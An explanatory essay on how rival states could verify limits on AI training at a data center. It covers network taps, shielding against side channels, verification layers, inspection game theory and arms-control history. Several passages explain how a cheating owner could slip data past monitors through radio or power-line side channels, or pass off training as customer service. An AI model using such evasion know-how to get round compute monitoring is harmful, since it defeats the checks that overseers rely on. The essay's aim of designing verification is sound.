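Nobody can block every possible route around the taps. The design relies instead on an idea from cryptography called the covert adversary, meaning a cheat who will break the rules only if it expects to stay undetected. Such a cheat gives up when:

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a state would lose ten times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, a detection chance of just over 10% should be enough to deter it. Inspectors can add different checks until the chance of detection is high enough. A cheating state has to get past all of them every time, although it can practise in secret on a copy of the equipment.

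This seems a reasonable description of a state that values the agreement. It fits less well if a state believes that a short lead in AI would be decisive, because the expected gain could then exceed almost any penalty. Such a state might also expel the inspectors and train openly, though the taps would make that obvious because their codes would stop arriving.

The assumption also protects the rival better than the owner. A rival that catches the owner in the middle of a forbidden run still has time to respond, but by the time the owner catches the rival's equipment sending out a training method, the rival already has the method.

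### Allowing a few kilobits per second

A cheating owner could try to get data past the taps through a side channel, such as radio signals from the machines or electrical signals in the power cables. Cankaya's MIRI study, based on three weeks of research, looks for defences that inspectors could add to existing data centers. It proposes tolerating leaks of a few kilobits per second, because stopping all leaks would cost far more. At 5 kilobits per second, even a fairly small model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to move in or out.

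The calculation rests on a formula from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the most data that a channel can carry per second, *B* is the width of its frequency band, and *S*/*N* is the signal's strength divided by the noise's. Inspectors can weaken the signal with metal walls and filters, and add noise with a jammer. To limit a one-gigahertz band to 1 kilobit per second, they would have to make the hidden signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some shielded enclosures weaken radio signals by much more than that, but an enclosure around AI racks needs openings for power, cooling and cables.

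In MIRI's example, each group of eight racks sits inside a thin metal enclosure with filters on the power lines and a jammer inside. Sensors monitor for signals that shouldn't be there, either by subtracting the jammer's noise, which the inspecting party knows exactly, or by measuring during short pauses in the jamming. Inspectors also search for hidden transmitters during unannounced visits. To cheat, someone has to send a signal strong enough to get through the noise but too weak for the sensors to detect.

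MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or at most about 0.5% of the racks' own cost. For the example site's 1,250 racks, the total would be $5 million to $23 million. The estimate assumes mass production and leaves out guards and inspections. MIRI is particularly unsure about the price of power filters, which manufacturers now build mostly by hand.

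The tolerance of a few kilobits applies only to an owner hiding computing from the inspectors, because the owner would have to move a lot of data for the cheating to be worthwhile. In the evaluation room, the same tolerance would let the rival's equipment send out a short training method in less than a second. Cankaya says the room needs much stricter isolation, which should be affordable because the room could be as small as three racks.

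### Training is harder to check than customer service

A group of a few hundred accelerators can run a model that answers customers on its own, so a tap at the group's edge records both the questions going in and the answers coming out. A large training run spreads over many such groups, which constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Cankaya says inspectors would need to either treat the whole cluster as one group or sample the very fast connections between groups. Simple glass splitters have not yet been shown in tests to work well enough on those connections.

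Rerunning the work exactly is also difficult because AI chips round their numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. Two runs of the same job can therefore give slightly different results even if no one cheats. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding exactly for a model with 4 billion parameters by recording details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together, though a frontier training run would be a far larger test.

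The example site's promise is about training, so checking it directly depends on the less developed half of the system. The inspectors could instead confirm that 576 million hours went into serving customers and count all other hours as training. An honest owner would then also have to account for idle and broken chips, but it wouldn't have to let anyone rerun its most secret work.

### How other designs protect secrets

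Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, which they call layers, to verify what large numbers of AI chips do. Three use technology and three rely on people. They differ a good deal in what they could reveal and whom they require the two sides to trust:

| Layer | What it could reveal | Whom or what the two sides must trust | Built or tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Potentially everything the chips do, unless the analysis stays confidential | The chip's designers, makers and suppliers | Some features are in commercial chips, but using them to verify a treaty raises unsolved problems |
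| Network taps | Data passing between chips, possibly including parts of a model | A device that both sides have vetted, and the computers that analyse its data | Ordinary taps exist, but no treaty-grade version is known |
| Power meters and other analog sensors | Power use and timing, plus the code and data needed to rerun declared work | The sensors and a secure set of computers | Small laboratory tests |
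| Whistleblower programs | Whatever an employee knows and decides to report | The employee and whoever receives the report | Other fields have them, and they could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Anything that staff let slip | The interviewers | Other treaties have used them |
| National intelligence | Anything a spy can find, with no agreed limit | Each state trusts its own agencies | Already in use |

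The first layer could give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips do, so a flaw in it could also expose the most. Relying on it would mean trusting a supply chain that a rival government might have infiltrated. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may have to be replaced, which could mean replacing all 100,000 chips at the example site.

They name FlexHEGs, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, as an example of the second layer. These are secure devices that sit next to the AI chips, intercept the data passing between them and check it against the work that the owner declared. The raw data can stay inside the device, so the inspecting party needs to see only the result, much as in Cankaya's system. But both sides have to trust the same device while it handles unencrypted data. Cankaya's taps and evaluation room let each side rely on its own equipment, but they require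 more machines and guards. The strongest versions of the second layer also need redesigned hardware around the chips, so they would suit future data centers better than the example site.

Power meters don't read any data, which makes them seem less intrusive, but they can't confirm that a declared job was what the owner said it was. To check that, inspectors have to rerun part of the job on secure computers, which means giving those computers the owner's code, data and perhaps weights. The meters then help to check that the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. Baker and colleagues expect that small amounts of hidden work could escape notice within the meters' margins of error. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) also examines the limits of checking AI work by its power use.

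The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, but they offer the least control over what information gets out. An employee who reports a secret training run will probably have to describe it. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping whistleblower programs narrow in scope and their reports confidential, which would reduce the damage. An interviewer could agree on the subjects beforehand, though one careless answer could still reveal a method that the evaluation room was built to protect.

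### What still needs testing

No complete version of Cankaya's system is publicly known to exist, but many of its parts do. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, and university researchers have built a switch that removes hidden messages from network traffic. That switch is programmable, which leaves more room for tampering, and as of June 2026 nobody had built one with its functions fixed in the hardware. The engineering company Amodo Design has run early experiments on wiping the memory of AI machines in a way that an outsider can verify. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

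Cankaya calls the working paper a draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Much of the case for the system, including the estimate that the side-channel defences would be cheap, comes from this one researcher. The most useful next test would have one team try to run undeclared work on a small monitored cluster while another tries to get a secret out of the evaluation room.

Researchers have begun to measure the second kind of leak. The work Daley cites showed a way to measure and reduce what each of six limited tasks revealed. Daley also wants tests in which the other side asks many questions and combines the answers with information from elsewhere. At the example site, a truthful "yes" every month would tell the rival more than one every year.

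## Is the assurance worth the security cost?

Whether the owner of the example site should accept any of these checks depends on what it gets in return. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of this bargain, in which one state could secretly build weapons and another wants to monitor it. In the model, a deal is possible only if some level of monitoring is likely enough to detect cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better by exploiting what it learns.

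### The two conditions

In each round of the model, the first state decides whether to try to arm. Trying costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the other state still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the first state admits inspectors. The deal deters secret cheating if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *P*) − *k*

The left side is what a cheating state expects to lose. *S* is the surplus the two states create by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. The square bracket is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the new weapons exist and everyone knows it or because the monitors caught the attempt. The right side is what the cheating state expects to gain. *W* is what it could get once it has the weapons, and *P* is what it gets if the other side punishes it.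 δ is below 1 because both states value future benefits less than immediate ones.

The second condition concerns the security of the inspected state:

1 + δ*E* − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*C*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The 1 at the start is the value of the round in which the deal breaks down. *E* is what the monitoring state could get by starting an arms race or a war while its rival is still open to inspection. The terms after *E* are what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, where *C* is its prospects if that attempt fails. The right side is the total value the two states can share if they never fight, at 1 per round. If breaking the deal is worth more to the two states together than keeping it, no division of the benefits will satisfy both.

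More openness raises τ, which helps to meet the first condition. It can also raise *E*, which makes the second harder to meet. If τ_min is the least openness that deters cheating and τ_max is the most that is safe, inspections can support a deal only when:

τ_min ≤ τ_max

Suppose a rival will accept a deal only if inspections give it at least a 60% chance of catching a forbidden training run. If the access required becomes dangerous for the owner only when that chance exceeds 75%, an inspection arrangement that gives a chance between 60% and 75% is acceptable to both sides. If access becomes dangerous at 50%, no arrangement will work, even though both sides would prefer a deal to a race.

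The model also implies that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would be possible no matter how tempting it was to cheat. Such monitoring would leave each side as strong as it would have been anyway, and both would save the cost of the race. This result seems to contradict the common view that no state would give up a decisive lead in AI, because the model lets the two states divide whatever they are disputing as they like, so the one behind can always offer the leader enough to stop. In practice, it is hard to think of an offer that would match lasting dominance, and Daley expects a state that believes in such dominance to have no incentive to join.

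### Battleships, bombers and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the model against the history of arms control. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. They never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. Those limits would have required inspectors, since a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers.

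Britain opposed such inspections because it had a weakness to hide. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. An AI developer could have a similar secret. If the example site's chips break down far more often than its investors think, an inspection report meant for a foreign rival could harm the developer mainly by alerting those investors.

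Cold War talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side check the other without entering its territory. But satellites couldn't reliably track the mobile missiles covered by the INF Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides agreed only after the United States narrowed its request to something like the factory-gate monitoring at Votkinsk.

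The evidence from Iraq is unusually direct. In captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but governments had many other reasons to arm, so this figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also judge the severity of the trade-off partly from what officials said, and officials who disliked an agreement for other reasons had a motive to cite security. But the warship treaties are good evidence for the model, because the same governments, in the same years, limited what they could see from outside but failed to limit the rest.

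On this evidence, the example site is a difficult case. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the forbidden activity is quick, resembles civilian work and happens in a building that holds other secrets. Its owner can start a training job with one command, on the same chips that serve its customers, and some of those customers may be military.

### Why better sensors may not help

A better sensor outside a rival's borders makes agreements easier, because a state would use it for spying whether or not it had signed one. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that a better sensor inside the rival's buildings may make them harder. It can detect more violations but also collect more secrets, so the inspected state may refuse to let it in.

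Her remedy, which she calls demonstrable control, requires that the inspected state be able to limit what a tool collects and see for itself that the limit holds. The state can decide where a human inspector goes and for how long, but it can't stop the inspector from looking around or check what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is easier to accept because both sides can agree on its resolution and where it points.

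AI does badly on this test. To prove that an AI system extracts only the agreed facts, the monitoring state might have to reveal how the system works, which may be secret. Even the system's designers can't fully explain some of its results. And if the monitoring state has good AI at home, the inspected state can no longer tell which harmless-looking details are safe to release. Vaynman therefore suspects that cameras and human observers, though not especially good at catching cheating, will remain the main tools of arms control because everyone knows what they can detect.

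So the owner of the example site should probably prefer a power sensor that physically can't take more than one reading a minute to one that takes millions and is supposed to discard most of them. The cruder sensor would also detect less. Vaynman suggests that rivals develop more capable tools together from the start, as the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes did even when relations were tense.

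### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. According to Daley, Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the negotiations failed. The treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

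Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. Neither came from a scientific calculation. If seismographs left 50 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test, inspecting three at random would give a 6% chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would give a 14% chance. Inspectors could do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but no formula determines what chance is high enough.

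Opponents of the ban could also use real scientific uncertainty to raise the standard for verification. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how practical this was depended on assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces it would leave. Opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and call the ban unverifiable.

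Daley thinks politics of this kind would drive the loop in which fear of spying leads to restricted access, which leads to doubt and then to demands for more access. Politicians in the rival's capital would use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which takes more access to meet. Better AI speeds up the loop because it helps the rival detect violations and spy. At the example site, an argument could start over whether a system that might miss 10 million hours of training, about 3% of the promised limit, is good enough, and engineers couldn't settle it by estimating the size of the gap.

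### How the optimists see it

Harack and colleagues think workable trade-offs are likely for most of the AI agreements they examined. Negotiators can adjust many terms separately, such as which chips to cover, how certain the rival has to be and how long to wait before checking the data. An owner that rejects one combination may accept another. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often use physical access in place of technology that isn't ready.

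Physical access is a doubtful remedy for this problem because it weakens the owner's security. Scher and Thiergart also assume enormous political will, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but on a global scale. Governments as frightened as that might tolerate leaks they would refuse today.

The optimists and Daley disagree less than it seems about what a rival can find out by itself. Harack and colleagues point out that there is no trade-off if spies have already discovered everything an inspection could reveal. That is nearly true of the example site's location and power supply, but not of what its chips compute. Daley's proposed agreement also relies on records from the chips' operators. In the model, outside monitoring of training falls below τ_min, so the rival needs the owner's help.

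The main disagreement is about devices that nobody has fully tested. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install monitoring hardware outside the AI chips with as little as several months of focused work, though they acknowledge that the difficulty and cost of doing this at scale are uncertain. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order". Daley considers it conjecture that any system could prove compliance without exposing secrets when the other side is a state.

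Daley's caution fits the present evidence better, since nobody has publicly tested a complete system against a skilled attacker. But his loop isn't inevitable. The INF negotiators got out of a similar one when the side demanding access asked for less and chose a narrower measurement. Daley recommends that rivals start testing equipment together before their positions harden. An international group of scientists did this with equipment for monitoring nuclear tests and contributed to the later test-ban treaty's monitoring system, but the work took two decades.

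The owner could also avoid part of the trade-off by giving up some convenience instead of secrecy. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers but not the much larger amounts of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. If the example site set aside 66,000 accelerators for customers, it would have about 516 such groups. Inspectors would check the connections without needing to read any code.

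The owner would lose the freedom to move those chips back to training quickly. It might also have to show inspectors some of its wiring, and, as with RAND's sealed halls, the chips' outputs could still be used for training elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman describe a more extreme option from the interwar years. The great powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but this would probably have harmed their economies too much.

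### Opening up alone

In the model, the inspected state opens up in return for a reward, and without a deal it stays closed. A developer that opens up alone gets no such reward. It becomes less secure at once, while its rival can read the records, learn from them and keep training. The rival may not take the offer as a sign of good faith. Its intelligence service would want the access whether or not its government wanted to slow down.

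Still, a developer might have reasons to go first. It may want to convince its own government, its customers or the public, none of whom need to reciprocate. It may also hope to put pressure on others. Vaynman suggests that if honest states had a cheap and safe way to prove their compliance, another state's reluctance to use it might be a sign that it was not complying. OpenAI's quick pledge to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators is a small example of such pressure, but it is weak evidence of whether a Chinese developer would respond to an American one, or the reverse.

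An owner that wants to go first could begin by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its job log every month. If the rival later agreed to open its own records, the owner could show the old log to an agreed checker and prove that it hadn't rewritten anything since. The commitment wouldn't prove that the log was true when it was made, so the checker would also need other evidence. If no deal came, the owner would have revealed very little.

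### Four options for the example site

The owner could choose among four ways to support its claim that it used no more than 300 million hours for training:

| Option | What it proves | Additional disclosure | Can the owner undo the exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a yearly total | Very little, but the owner has made a claim that a whistleblower or spy could disprove | The rough scale of the year's training | No, though the figure soon goes out of date |
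| Give banded records to a neutral body | That the owner's figures are consistent with one another and with its declared chips | Monthly activity in broad ranges, plus anything that leaks from the body's files | It can stop sending records but can't be sure of recovering old copies |
| Host a managed visit | That the site holds roughly the declared number of chips | Layout, routines and whatever the inspectors remember | It can refuse the next visit, but the layout may stay the same for years |
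| Install monitors | Possibly the training hours themselves, if the devices work | Very little if they work, and possibly methods or weights if they don't | It can remove the devices but can't recover what they leaked |

The rival could answer its question directly only with the monitors, which are also the least tested option. A visit exposes more than banded records in some ways, and it proves something different. A neutral body with banded records and a chip count from a visit could catch an owner that reported impossible figures, but not one that labelled training as customer service.

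None of the four lets the owner take back what outsiders have learned. In practice, they differ in how quickly the information loses its value and how easily the owner can stop giving more. A rival would probably treat the removal of monitors as evidence of cheating, whereas a company that publishes one yearly figure can leave it out the next year with less alarm.

For an owner acting alone, the yearly total and the monthly commitment seem worth publishing, since they add little security risk. Banded records make sense if the body holding them is secure and somebody other than the rival cares what they show. Installed monitors are hard to justify until the rival accepts the same devices in its own data centers.

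### How much risk of theft is acceptable?

The owner gains if opening up makes its rival more likely to slow down, and loses if it makes theft more likely. In a simple calculation, opening up is worthwhile if:

added chance that the rival slows down × value of the slowdown > added chance of theft × loss from theft

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the owner would gain $5 billion if its rival slowed down for five years, and would lose $20 billion if its best model's weights were stolen.

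| Situation | Added chance of a slowdown | Expected gain | Added chance of theft | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious talks, good monitors | 20 percentage points | $1 billion | 1 percentage point | $0.2 billion |
| Serious talks, poor monitors | 20 percentage points | $1 billion | 8 percentage points | $1.6 billion |
| Opening up alone, good monitors | 2 percentage points | $0.1 billion | 1 percentage point | $0.2 billion |

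During serious talks, opening up is worthwhile if it raises the chance of theft by less than 5 percentage points, so the owner should accept good monitors and refuse poor ones. If the owner opens up alone and the rival hardly responds, the threshold falls to half a percentage point, and even good monitors are too risky.

The risk of theft also grows with the length of the exposure. If the good monitors add a 1% chance of theft each year they stay, the chance of at least one theft over five years is 4.9%. The expected loss is then about $0.98 billion, which cancels nearly all of the $1 billion gain.

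The comparison should count only the risk that monitoring adds. If hackers already have a 20% chance of stealing the weights, a monitoring device with an independent 5% chance of leaking them raises the total to 24%, an increase of four points rather than five. A badly protected developer therefore has slightly less to lose from monitoring than a well-protected one, though it would do better to fix its security first.

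Nobody can measure these probabilities well enough to decide by calculation alone, because leaks from past inspections may remain unknown and monitors in AI data centers have no track record. The calculation also leaves out people outside the company, who could be harmed by stolen weights and would get most of the benefit of a slower race. A government might therefore reasonably forbid outside access that the developer wants to allow, or require access that it doesn't.

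### Who should do the checking?

In theory, a third party could remove the trade-off by seeing everything and telling the rival only whether the owner had complied. But Coe and Vaynman argue that the rival may suspect the third party is biased and would keep quiet about a violation, and the owner may fear that the rival has agents inside it, as the United States did in UNSCOM.

The owner could reduce both fears by dividing the work among three groups. The rival's own inspectors could count the chips, because they would trust their own count and learn fairly little from it. A neutral body could hold the banded records without sending anyone into the halls. Private evaluators could continue to test models without seeing the job log. No outsider would then have all the information, but a cheat might exploit the gaps between what each group sees. The three groups would therefore have to compare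 a few agreed figures.

Computers could do some of the checking instead of people. Harack and colleagues note that a rival will probably trust a human assessor somewhat more than a fully automated test, while the owner will worry about what the assessor remembers. One possible compromise is to call in a person only when the automated result is unclear. A state that leaves an agreement might also seize any equipment on its territory, so the owner would be unwise to store its recorded traffic on any machine in the rival's country.

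### When security is an excuse

People sometimes raise security objections to hide embarrassing facts. During the INF negotiations, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. Coe and Vaynman think this change of mind helped make the treaty possible. AI companies also have embarrassing facts to hide, including idle chips, failed training runs and broken safety promises.

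Outsiders can test an owner's objection to an inspection without learning the secret behind it. An honest owner should be able to say what kind of information is at risk and how the inspection would expose it. The owner should also offer another way to answer the inspectors' question, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires of states that limit access. Outsiders can also look at how the owner treats other visitors, such as repair contractors.

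A refusal by itself is weak evidence of cheating, as Iraq's obstruction of UNSCOM showed.

The inspecting side can also misuse the argument. Vaynman notes that some people may want inspections because they improve spying, and they can describe every remaining doubt as a flaw that only more access will fix. Daley wants new demands for access to rest on tested evidence. Independent experts would agree beforehand on what kind of attacker to assume, disclose who funds them and repeat one another's tests. For sensitive questions, a panel with security clearance or the trust of both sides would examine the details and publish only its conclusions and how uncertain they are. The panel could also hear the owner's reasons for keeping a room closed. An owner that refused to explain itself even to the panel would have a much weaker claim to be protecting a legitimate secret.
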